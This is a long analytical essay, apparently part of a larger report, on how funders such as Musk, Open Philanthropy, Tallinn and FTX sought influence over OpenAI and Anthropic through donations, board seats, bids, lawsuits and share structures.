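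The merger would have done more to solve OpenAI's funding problem than to settle who should control it. Tesla is a listed company whose directors have duties to its shareholders, most of whom had bought into a carmaker. In September, when Musk seemed likely to use Tesla to buy a chip company for OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman had pointed out that Tesla's duty to maximise returns did not match OpenAI's mission. Inside Tesla, OpenAI would have been subject to that duty and to Musk's authority as chief executive. According to Brockman's notes from November 2017, the founders' first choice was a for-profit company of their own, but they preferred staying a nonprofit to joining Tesla.

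Musk left the board in February 2018, after failing to get control of OpenAI. He told the staff that he supported their attempt to raise billions of dollars and would pursue AGI at Tesla. But he went back to watching the company. According to California Insider, Zilis asked him whether she should stay close to OpenAI "to keep info flowing", and he told her to stay "close and friendly" while he tried to move three or four of its people to Tesla.

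OpenAI's leaders avoided having an owner but still needed the money. In March 2019 they set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit, with a cap on investors' returns, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that year. Musk had been right that several hundred million dollars would not be enough, but Tesla was not the only company that could supply the rest. His departure helped make him a competitor, since he left to build AGI elsewhere and founded xAI in 2023. Judging the refusal means weighing the danger of Musk controlling OpenAI against the dangers of depending on Microsoft and of having another laboratory in the race. The founders could have foreseen some of this, since in their 2017 notes they had already discussed the risk that Musk would start a competitor.

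### The $97.4 billion offer

On 10 February 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, sent OpenAI's board a letter of intent to buy "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc. Toberoff (2025) listed xAI and the investment firms Baron Capital, Valor, Atreides and Vy among the buyers. The venture firm 8VC, led by Joe Lonsdale, and the investment fund of Hollywood executive Ari Emanuel also took part.

OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit, controlled the subsidiary that made ChatGPT, but Microsoft, other investors and employees had claims on much of the subsidiary's profits. The bidders offered to buy the nonprofit's control and its own financial claim, not the other parties' claims. This is why a bid of $97.4 billion was not absurd, even though investors had valued the company at $157 billion four months before.

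The offer was $97.375 billion in cash, Fortune (2025) reported. It ran until 10 May, and the buyers asked for access to OpenAI's facilities, equipment, books and records. They also wrote that the purchase would not depend on outside loans, according to a separate Fortune (2025) article. Buyers normally ask to inspect a company before paying for it, but one of these buyers, xAI, competed directly with OpenAI. Just considering the offer seriously could therefore have given xAI information it had no other right to see.

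Musk presented the bid as a way to make OpenAI again the "safety-focused force for good it once was", according to a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE's *Consortium led by Elon Musk makes $97.4B offer for OpenAI* (2025). The bidders reportedly planned to merge OpenAI with xAI, according to GZERO Media's *Elon Musk wants to buy OpenAI*. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for turning a charity into a business, and his bid would have sold the charity's assets to a group that included his own for-profit company.

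Altman declined the same day on X, formerly Twitter, and offered to buy the social network for $9.74 billion, a tenth of the bid for OpenAI. Musk had paid $44 billion for it. OpenAI's board later unanimously rejected Musk's bid.

Musk had also approached another competitor, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (formerly Facebook), about financing the bid, according to an OpenAI court filing described in *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg* (Rogelberg, 2025). Neither Zuckerberg nor Meta signed the letter. On its website, OpenAI now accuses the two men of coordinating repeated attempts to undermine it, which goes well beyond what the filing established. But the approach is hard to reconcile with Musk's stated purpose, because Meta was building its own advanced AI and Zuckerberg had once dismissed Musk's fears about the technology as "hysterical".

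OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" meant to disrupt its fundraising. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that in August 2025 the judge allowed OpenAI to pursue this claim. This meant that the allegation was legally sufficient, not that she believed it. Toberoff explained the bid differently. The Guardian's *Elon Musk-led investor group offers $97bn to buy OpenAI* quotes him as saying that if the board was determined to make OpenAI a fully for-profit company, it was vital that the charity "be fairly compensated". Capacity Media's *Musk’s $97.4bn bid to buy OpenAI falls short* reports that he also said the group would raise its bid and match any other.

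Two days after the offer, Musk's lawyers told the court that he would withdraw it if OpenAI stopped its conversion. This suggests that he cared more about stopping Altman's plan than about buying OpenAI. The bid could still have been serious, since it came with named investors and a price, and the bidders might well have bought OpenAI if the board had agreed. Even a refused bid would have helped Musk by making the conversion more expensive and harder to defend.

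### How a refused bid can raise the price

Charity law made the conversion vulnerable. A charity's directors hold its assets for its purpose, so if they give up a business to private investors, the charity has to receive fair value. State attorneys general can intervene if it doesn't. For OpenAI, these were the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was registered, and California, where it was based.

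Before February 2025, there was no market price for control of OpenAI. The board could have relied on an adviser's estimate, and the future shareholders had an interest in a low one. Musk's offer gave the attorneys general a figure to compare with such an estimate. *Elon Musk's $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI could cause problems* (Nolan, 2025) pointed out the next day that this threatened Altman's plan even though Altman had no intention of selling.

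If the board had meant to give the charity a quarter of a company worth $157 billion, or about $39 billion in shares, it would have had to explain why it was accepting that from its friends after refusing $97.4 billion in cash from Musk. The charity would have needed 62% of the company at that valuation to match his offer.

The directors would have had some good arguments for accepting less than Musk offered. A charity does not have to sell to the highest bidder if the sale would damage its mission, and a letter of intent does not guarantee payment. Musk was also bidding for control, which usually costs more than the same number of shares without it. The board could therefore have accepted a lower price if it had reasons that would satisfy the attorneys general. The offer was the strongest objection to a plan in which the charity gave up control, because Musk had offered to buy control.

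In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. In October, a restructuring turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also consider a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and received about 26% of its shares, worth roughly $130 billion. Microsoft received about 27%. Ordinary shares replaced the old claims, whose returns had been capped. The two attorneys general let the plan proceed after obtaining commitments on safety and on the Foundation's authority.

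The Foundation's $130 billion stake is worth a third more than Musk offered. OpenAI's value was rising so fast that the same percentage was worth very different amounts within a year, so the increase doesn't show that his bid worked.

| Valuation of OpenAI | Share needed to match $97.4 billion | Value of a 26% share |
|---|---|---|
| $157 billion (October 2024) | 62% | $41 billion |
| $300 billion (March 2025) | 32% | $78 billion |
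| $500 billion (October 2025) | 19% | $130 billion |

At either of the first two valuations, the share that the Foundation eventually received would have been worth less than Musk's offer. It passed his figure because investors had come to value the whole company at more than three times as much. The two sums are also hard to compare, since Musk offered cash for control, while the Foundation kept control and holds shares that it can't quickly sell. The bid may have helped the Foundation get a larger percentage or keep control, but the board was also under pressure from the attorneys general, former employees and Musk's lawsuit. The bid probably made a cheap settlement harder to defend, but how much the charity gained from it is unknown.

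The restructuring settled who legally controls OpenAI and what the charity owns. Neither it nor the trial determined whether the founders had broken a promise to Musk. The jury found in May 2026 that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). A future buyer would still need the Foundation's consent to take control.

### The buyer's own power

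Each of Musk's bids would have replaced an owner or manager he distrusted with Musk himself. In 2013 this might have looked like a modest risk, since he had no AI laboratory. By 2025 he controlled xAI and X and had a prominent role in the Trump administration, which could influence AI policy. Buying OpenAI would have given him two of the leading American laboratories. Amelia Martella, a corporate law specialist at Fordham University, told Rogelberg that she did not necessarily disagree with Musk's criticism of the restructuring, but that he was probably "looking to control all of the successful AI companies".

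Musk's record at xAI gives little reason to think that having a worried owner solves the problem. At the 2026 trial he agreed that running an AI company for profit creates "some safety risk" and that this applies to xAI. SpaceX had recently bought xAI. *Book review* finds Musk's old fear of AI under a big corporation strange to read now that his own AI company belongs to a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

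There is still a serious case for such a purchase. Somebody will control a powerful AI company, and an owner who fears the technology may be willing to stop a dangerous project when directors answering to ordinary investors would not. A single owner can also act quickly. But the same power would let him continue when everyone else wanted to stop, so the case depends on his judgement staying good for as long as he is in charge, and on the judgement of whoever inherits his shares.

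A buyer could reduce this danger by limiting his power before he takes over, for example by agreeing to a fixed date when his majority ends or to independent directors he can't remove. Hassabis and Suleyman proposed a nine-member board to share power in this way, but Alphabet had no need to accept it. Musk was in a better position to offer such limits in 2017, because his co-founders wanted to work with him and, by their own account, came close to accepting his terms. Altman testified that Musk would not put even a temporary limit in writing.

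## Money for a seat on the board: OpenAI

OpenAI was a nonprofit and had no shares to sell in its first three years, so a donor who wanted influence had to join its board or threaten to stop giving. Musk did both, and Open Philanthropy made a board seat part of its grant. Both donors got a close view of the laboratory, but it is hard to name a decision that either changed.

### A pledge of a billion dollars

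Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, proposed the laboratory to Musk in May 2015 as a "Manhattan Project for AI". In the email, reproduced in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he suggested that a nonprofit could hold the technology on behalf of the world while its researchers earned start-up pay if the work succeeded. Musk replied, "Probably worth a conversation". Both men wanted a counterweight to Google. In an outline a month later, Altman argued that the laboratory should use general AI to empower individuals, because a future in which many people had the technology seemed safest.

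Altman and Brockman first planned to raise $100 million. According to OpenAI, Musk thought that figure would sound hopeless, told them to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. The nonprofit raised about $135 million, less than a seventh of what it had announced, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

Musk paid in instalments, which gave him more leverage than a single large gift would have, because Altman had to keep asking for money. In February 2016 Altman asked for $20 million a year for three years, in an email that Tech Emails lists among the trial exhibits. Musk eventually gave $38 million, well short of that request. In another exchange, Musk told Altman that he did not want to fund something that went in "the wrong direction".

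Musk was also co-chair of the board, so he could see as much of OpenAI's work as he had time for. He planned to visit every week or two to learn how near "something dangerous" was. He had owned DeepMind shares for the same reason, but he was far better placed at OpenAI, where his co-founders sent him their research plans and estimates of how many computers they would need. He is not known to have seen anything there that he thought dangerous. OpenAI was mostly training programs to play games and control a robot hand, and when one of them beat leading Dota 2 players, he wanted a bigger company.

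Musk got some things from OpenAI that had little to do with safety. Early in 2017 he asked it to send people to help fix Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. OpenAI says four of its staff, including Brockman and Sutskever, spent significant time on this. One of the four, Andrej Karpathy, then went to work for Tesla. A donor who borrowed an ordinary charity's employees for his own company would be expected to justify it.

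Musk stopped paying in the autumn of 2017, during the quarrel over who would control a for-profit OpenAI. In early October Zilis relayed his terms for keeping it a nonprofit. He wanted two more seats on the board, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever to stay for a time, and an agreement that they would not recruit their colleagues if they left. In return he might have started paying again, but they never accepted the terms.

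By Musk's own count, his share of the funding should have put him in a strong position. According to Brockman's notes, Musk complained that November that he had supplied 70% of the cash after expecting to be one donor among several, and that Moskovitz had donated but "doesn't even show up personally". But Reid Hoffman had stepped in to cover salaries, and Open Philanthropy had committed $10 million a year. That was little compared with the up to $150 million Brockman thought OpenAI might need in 2018, though it may have made Musk's terms slightly easier to refuse by weakening any threat to stop giving.

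Musk had less insight into OpenAI after he left the board in February 2018. That December he wrote that the probability of OpenAI being relevant was 0%. In 2020 he tweeted that he had "no control & only very limited insight" into it and that his confidence in its safety was "not high", according to Fortune's *Elon Musk history with ChatGPT maker OpenAI* (2022). His donations had given him good information for a little over two years, when the systems were still weak.

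### What Open Philanthropy paid for

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI could spend the money as it saw fit, and Open Philanthropy would receive no equity. Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director. Open Philanthropy made the grant mainly to get close to OpenAI, writing in *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) that the case for it "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

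Open Philanthropy reasoned that only a few organisations outside universities and government did leading research, employed top researchers and openly aimed to build AI that would transform society. It expected these organisations to strongly influence whether other researchers took safety work seriously, and to shape policy if such AI came soon. It thought that if such AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that worked only on reducing risk. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it wanted to be close enough to react to events rather than back one line of research. It described its general approach as investing a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

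Open Philanthropy named OpenAI and DeepMind as the two organisations that best fitted this description. It was unsure about Vicarious because the company published so little about its research. Yet Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, had led Vicarious's $15 million funding round five years earlier. Confidentiality may have kept Good Ventures from sharing whatever it knew with Open Philanthropy's staff. If so, the investment had not helped the people who most needed that information to decide where to give.

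OpenAI had originally asked only for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger grant. Moskovitz has since written that Altman would have been happy to have them involved but was not pressing for it. This suggests that OpenAI did not regard the board seat as a great concession, and early investors in start-ups commonly get one.

Open Philanthropy disliked OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because some discoveries might have to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had accepted that it might need to keep some technology private for safety, and Open Philanthropy no longer saw a clear disagreement. It expected new disagreements and counted this in favour of the partnership, because the two organisations could learn from arguing.

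Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week. He would encourage work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and analysis of the policy problems that advanced AI might bring. He would also push for high-quality basic research, which could make OpenAI both safer and better at building AI.

The funder was wary of paying for too much of any organisation's budget. A dependent organisation answers mainly to one funder, who then gets the blame for what it does and may give it bad advice that nobody else corrects. The funder's $30 million was between a fifth and a quarter of everything the nonprofit raised from donors, so other donors could influence it too. But if several funders keep each other from dominating an organisation, they also limit the influence of the one who cares most about safety.

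### Friends, critics and results

Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two leading organisations. It did not say which advisers, so OpenAI employees may have helped to recommend OpenAI.

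Disclosing these ties let readers discount the judgement, but did not make it independent. The ties did help with keeping watch. Karnofsky could probably learn more about the mood at the laboratory from the people he lived with than from board papers, just as Musk had more access to DeepMind through friends than through shares. Friends inside an organisation help a funder watch it, but make it harder to decide impartially whether to keep funding it.

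In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) wrote that the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that if the sum was too small to matter to OpenAI, then OpenAI must be getting something else, the endorsement of an important safety funder. The premise that the sum was too small looks weaker now, because most of the announced billion dollars never arrived and $10 million a year was useful. But he may still have been right about the endorsement. Researchers who worried about AI could more easily justify joining a laboratory that Open Philanthropy supported, which was a benefit to OpenAI beyond the money itself.

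Open Philanthropy said it would ask whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". It planned an informal review every year and a deeper one after three years, but does not seem to have published any findings. Moskovitz later wrote that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. He said Karnofsky made room for concerns about safety and governance and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. According to a second-hand report, an Open Philanthropy researcher said that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them.

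During Karnofsky's term, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a safety-minded project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI also put its new for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Nobody has shown that Karnofsky fought for either change, though a director responsible for safety and governance might have, and OpenAI's founders had their own reasons for both. He was also on the board when OpenAI took its first $1 billion from Microsoft, so anyone who credits him with the charter should probably hold him partly responsible for the investment too.

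The lack of visible results is only weak evidence that Karnofsky achieved nothing, because directors usually can't say publicly that they won an argument in the boardroom. But it is still a problem for anyone who wants to try the same approach. Open Philanthropy spent $30 million partly to learn whether such a seat was worth having, and other funders have learned almost nothing from its experience.

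Karnofsky left the board in 2021, the year that Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei, who was by then Karnofsky's wife, founded Anthropic. Had he stayed, he would have been a director of OpenAI while his wife helped run a competitor. Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University and had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board late that year. She did not represent Open Philanthropy, but its interest in OpenAI's governance may have continued through her after its formal seat ended.

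### Shivon Zilis, the go-between

Shivon Zilis came to OpenAI from venture capital. Brockman offered to make her chief operating officer in OpenAI's early days, but she thought a laboratory without products did not need one, and instead advised OpenAI unpaid for ten hours a week. She met Musk there and went on to work for several of his companies. During the 2017 negotiations, she often told Musk and one of his aides what the other founders had said to her.

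As Musk was leaving OpenAI's board in February 2018, she warned him that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. He told her to stay "close and friendly" with OpenAI. In the same reply, which California Insider prints, he said he planned to hire three or four of its people for Tesla and expected more to join over time without active recruiting.

In that reply, he was asking Zilis, OpenAI's adviser, to keep the laboratory's trust while he worked against its interests. A friend there who knew which staff were unhappy would be useful to someone planning to hire them. There is no sign that Zilis gave him names, and she suggested in court that the documents about hiring needed more context.

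Zilis defended herself by saying that she had carried messages for both sides. *Shivon Zilis was caught between Elon Musk, OpenAI, and motherhood* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports her testimony that the founders were "kind of bad at speaking together sometimes". OpenAI's own conduct supports her account. Altman invited her onto the board in 2020 although he knew she worked for Musk. OpenAI wrote in January 2026 that she had helped its leaders "navigate Elon's moods". As late as February 2023, Altman texted her to ask whether he should tweet something nice about Musk.

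Zilis had twins with Musk in 2021, and they agreed to keep his paternity secret. Local News Matters, a San Francisco Bay Area news site, reports that she told Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, when a media outlet was about to publish the story. The board then discussed whether she could remain and decided she could. For at least six months before her disclosure, the other directors could not judge a conflict of interest that they would have wanted to know about.

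It is less clear what Musk learned through her. Zilis testified that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him once she joined the board. Gold concludes from the trial evidence, in *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, that she effectively served as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until 2023. Both accounts could be largely true if she passed on moods and messages but kept board papers to herself. In December 2022, while she was still a director, Musk tweeted that he had only just learned of OpenAI's access to Twitter's data and needed to understand more about its governance and revenue plans. The tweet suggests that he had no reliable source on the board, unless he was pretending not to know.

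Her 2023 vote for OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is better evidence that she was not simply Musk's representative. Under the contract, Microsoft invested $10 billion and got greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property. Musk later told the court that this was the deal in which his co-founders "stole the charity". If he had relied on her to protect his idea of OpenAI, she did not do so in the decision he came to care about most.

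Zilis also saw things as a board member that worried her, including a proposal to buy a large amount of energy from Helion, a company trying to generate power from nuclear fusion. Altman and Brockman had a financial interest in Helion, which they disclosed, and they did not vote. She still thought the deal was "super out of left field", and it was one of several incidents that made her doubt Altman's candour. She had the kind of inside view that Musk had once wanted for himself, but she is not known to have used it to stop anything.

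### Musk starts xAI

The arrangement ended when Musk became a competitor. Within a few months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Altman found out that Musk was planning a new AI company and recruiting from OpenAI, according to a Washington Post article copied by SarkariForms. In February 2023 Zilis texted a friend that she had to resign from the board because Musk's "effort has become well known". She was sorry to go, but wrote that "there is nothing to be done" when the father of her babies was starting a competitor and would recruit from OpenAI.

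OpenAI dates the start of xAI to March 2023. In its counterclaims against Musk (OpenAI, 2025), its lawyers described xAI as an attempt to seize the technological lead "not for humanity but for Elon Musk". They were arguing OpenAI's side of a lawsuit, and Musk had plausible reasons to think that OpenAI had drifted from its purpose. But when he left OpenAI in 2018, he said he would build AGI at Tesla, so he had the idea of competing before ChatGPT was released.

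By then a competitor could learn a lot about OpenAI without an insider. At the trial, Musk was asked whether xAI had used distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, on OpenAI's models. He replied "Partly" and called it a general practice among AI companies. Anyone with an account can collect a chatbot's answers, though OpenAI's terms forbid using them to build a competing model. The released product was probably more useful to xAI's engineers than anything a friendly director could have told them.

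### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The nonprofit's directors still controlled the whole company, including the subsidiary into which Microsoft had put billions. Musk and Open Philanthropy no longer had representatives on the board. The episode still matters for donors because these directors together held full legal authority over the company, and a donor's seat gives only a fraction of that authority.

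The board had nine members at the start of the year, so a majority required five votes. Zilis, Reid Hoffman and Will Hurd, a former congressman, had since left, and four votes were now enough. Toner, Sutskever, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, voted to remove Altman. Musk had unintentionally helped make the removal easier by starting xAI, which made Zilis's position on the board impossible.

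The directors' main complaint was that they were not told about things they were supposed to oversee. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to Local News Matters, she testified for the 2026 trial that the board also "did not know about" the release of "ChatGPT-4" beforehand. She also learned that Microsoft had released a version without approval from the Deployment Safety Board, which the two companies had created to review risky models before release. She said she was "used to the board not being informed about things."

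Her account should worry anyone who wants a board seat in order to watch a developer. Directors have a right to information, but they mostly depend on executives to volunteer it, and they can't ask about a launch they haven't heard of. When OpenAI released another model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023 without the safety review, Altman told the board that the model didn't need one. Toner did say that the review process became "less slapdash" over time. Musk, as a co-founder in regular contact with the others, probably saw more in 2017 than the directors saw in 2023, when the systems were far more powerful.

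Speaking in public was also difficult. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper on AI safety that mentioned criticism of OpenAI, including that users could easily get around its products' safeguards. Altman asked to speak to her about it. He was concerned about its contents while the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection and competition agency, was investigating the company.

The directors had reasons besides safety for removing Altman. Senior executives had brought them "serious concerns" about him, and Toner cited a lack of honesty and resistance to oversight among the grounds for his removal. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year, according to Bloomberg Government. The board had support from some insiders and enough votes to remove Altman.

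The board gave in after employees threatened to resign and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to come. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat so strong. People who quit normally lose their colleagues and their work in progress, but these employees could have moved together to a company that had the computers they needed and rights to some of the technology. The directors would have kept legal control of an organisation with few people left in it. Many employees also had claims on the subsidiary's profits, which would have lost most of their value if OpenAI had collapsed.

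In 2017 Musk told his co-founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power, and they answered that it would matter less as the company came closer to AGI. In 2023 the staff's ability to leave was still enough to defeat the board, but they used it to bring back a chief executive whom safety-minded directors had removed. People worried about AI who praise this power usually have a different use in mind.

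The directors might have done better with more preparation. They gave the staff little warning and the public a short, vague explanation. Employees might have been slower to threaten to leave if they had heard the executives' complaints in detail. The directors didn't lose everything, since D'Angelo stayed on the board and Altman at first returned without his seat and accepted an investigation into what had happened. Boards of ordinary companies also dismiss chief executives without losing the staff, so OpenAI's experience doesn't show that such a vote must fail.

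The episode does make additional seats look like a poor way to spend money. The directors already had a majority, and another safety-minded vote would have changed nothing that week. They did not have enough support among the researchers and had no control over the company's money or computers. Donors could no longer provide that control. Microsoft's investment of $10 billion in 2023 was over 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant and more than 70 times the total the nonprofit had raised from donors.

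### Suing over a gift

Musk also tried to enforce his wishes in court. He first sued in February 2024, and that August he filed the federal case that later went to trial. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use his gifts for a particular purpose, and had unjustly enriched themselves, and he accused Microsoft of helping them. His demands included about $150 billion in damages to go to charity and an end to OpenAI's for-profit structure, according to Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. He later asked the court to remove Altman from the board.

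Musk's case was difficult partly because the alleged trust had to be inferred from what the founders had written to each other. A donor can put conditions into a gift agreement, such as a ban on creating a for-profit subsidiary without his consent, but Musk had no such clause. Zilis conceded under questioning that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid a for-profit subsidiary. In 2017, Musk himself had discussed creating a for-profit company, though he wanted to control it.

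The other difficulty was that Musk had to sue within three years, so he had to show that he had learned of the alleged breach after August 2021, as MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) explains. His continued contact with the company made this harder. OpenAI's lawyer took Zilis through documents showing that Musk had known about the for-profit subsidiary when OpenAI created it and had considered investing. He had declined, but said he was "supportive in spirit". A donor who stays well informed can object early, but he can lose the right to sue if he waits.

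On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors were advising the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she adopted their finding and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely. She also dismissed the claim against Microsoft. The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing, and neither they nor the judge decided whether Altman and Brockman had broken a trust or unjustly enriched themselves.

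Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). His lawyers face a problem because appeals courts seldom overturn a trial court's findings of fact, and when he learned something is a question of fact. Gonzalez Rogers said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

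The use of an advisory jury may help Musk's appeal a little. Shari Diamond, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Bloomberg Law (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026) that an advisory jury's verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court. The appeal judges would therefore review Gonzalez Rogers's own decision, not the jurors' unanimous verdict. Even if they overturned it, Musk would probably have to return to a trial court and prove that a promise had been made in the first place.

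## Funding a safety-minded competitor: Anthropic

Musk and Open Philanthropy gave money to a nonprofit and then tried to influence its leaders. In 2021 Tallinn and Moskovitz bought shares in Anthropic, a new company whose founders already shared many of their fears about AI.

Dario Amodei had been one of OpenAI's research leaders. According to people who spoke to Semafor, he and several colleagues left partly because they thought OpenAI was not focused enough on safety. Tallinn had met Amodei through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that was among the first to warn about AI. Tallinn had also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI but ended up giving it no money. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, Tallinn contacted him immediately.

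### The first $124 million

Tallinn told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". A start-up's first investors can have more influence than the size of their investment suggests, because they negotiate the first contracts, often take the first outside seat on the board, and ask the founders when the company will have a product to sell. If these investors fear the technology more than they want a return, the founders may get a few years to do research without anyone powerful asking about revenue.

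Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn has since argued that the founders could have raised as much from venture capital firms, perhaps at a better price. He thinks they did not want those firms' interest in profit to play a big part in their early strategy. If so, his investment did replace money from investors indifferent to safety. But this belief is also convenient for him, because it means that his investment did not create an extra competitor. He accepts that having backers known for their concern about AI may have helped Anthropic recruit its first staff, a benefit that an ordinary investor could not have provided.

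Anthropic's slowness to release a chatbot is some evidence that patient investors made a difference. Tallinn told Semafor that the company could have released Claude, which came out in March 2023, much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. Most of the money Anthropic had raised by the end of 2022 came from people who worried about AI, and none of them is known to have pressed for a launch. Still, ordinary investors often let a young company wait too, and founders who were worried themselves might have waited regardless of who owned the shares.

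Worried investors could supply most of Anthropic's money only while the company was small. Google had invested $300 million by early 2023. By October 2026 Anthropic had raised $141 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of its prospectus. The round that Tallinn led was less than a thousandth of that. An early investor who wants his caution to keep influencing the company after the first few years therefore needs something besides money, such as a director on the board, a contract or a rule in the company's charter.

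### A director he trusted

Tallinn turned down the board seat he could have had for leading the round. In April 2026 he told Steve Hsu, the physicist who hosts the Manifold podcast, that he had seen a seat as a conflict of interest. It would have interfered with his work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns for limits on AI. He had accepted a seat at DeepMind in 2011, before the institute existed.

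The conflict would have become obvious within two years. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on more powerful systems for six months. As a director, Tallinn would have owed loyalty to Anthropic while publicly asking it to pause its main work, with no assurance that its competitors would do the same. He would probably have had to stay out of the campaign or resign from the board.

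He still wanted someone on the board who would be "a good representative of the things that I'm worried about", as he told Semafor. He argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser got the seat and held it until May 2024.

Choosing a trusted director is a reasonable way to avoid the conflict, but it gives the investor less than it seems to, because the director has the same duty of loyalty that the investor wanted to escape and normally can't share confidential information without the company's permission. Muehlhauser also had ties to Anthropic through Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz and Tuna, who supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money, owned Anthropic shares, and Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, was married to Anthropic's president. Muehlhauser may have been an excellent director, but there is no public record of a decision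 that he changed, as there is none for Karnofsky at OpenAI.

Tallinn seems to have kept some access. Hsu described him as having a permanent observer's seat, and Tallinn did not correct him. The seat would have suited someone who wanted to follow the company while criticising the industry, though it gave him no vote.

### What happened to FTX's shares

FTX soon invested $500 million in Anthropic, four times as much as the first round had raised. This was most of the $580 million round Anthropic announced in April 2022, and FTX's shares carried no votes. Bankman-Fried was then one of the largest funders of AI safety work, so Anthropic's second big investment also came from someone who took the danger from AI seriously.

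FTX went bankrupt that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing from its customers. The managers of the bankrupt company sold the stake in two sales in 2024. The $884 million that Augment reports appears to cover only the first, which included about two-thirds of the shares. The second brought in about $450 million. The largest buyer, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, paid nearly $500 million. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried had begun his career, also bought some shares.

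The new owners had no obligation to care about AI safety or to spend their profits on it. Bankruptcy is an unusual way to lose a stake, but shares also change hands when their owner dies, divorces or needs cash, and the next owner may not have the same reasons for holding them.

Anthropic would have had a bigger problem if the shares had carried votes, because FTX's creditors could then have sold a say in the company's decisions to the highest bidder, unless a contract prevented it. By insisting on non-voting shares, the founders protected themselves from investors they had never met. But this also left Bankman-Fried, who provided far more of Anthropic's early money than Tallinn did, without a shareholder's vote to use for safety or any other purpose.

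### How the Long-Term Benefit Trust works

Anthropic's founders wanted people with no financial stake in the company to have some control over it. In 2023 they announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which owns a single special Class T share. The share pays nothing and has no expiry date, but it lets the trustees elect and remove most of the company's directors.

The Trust has five seats, one of which was empty in October 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names the four trustees at the time. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke is a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, who had joined that month, is a Harvard physicist. Trustees serve one-year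 terms and choose their own successors, so neither the founders nor the investors formally appoint them.

The trustees elect four of the seven directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board before the company's stock market listing. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Investors with preferred shares, the kind start-ups usually sell to their backers, had elected Razavi. The Trust's directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant.

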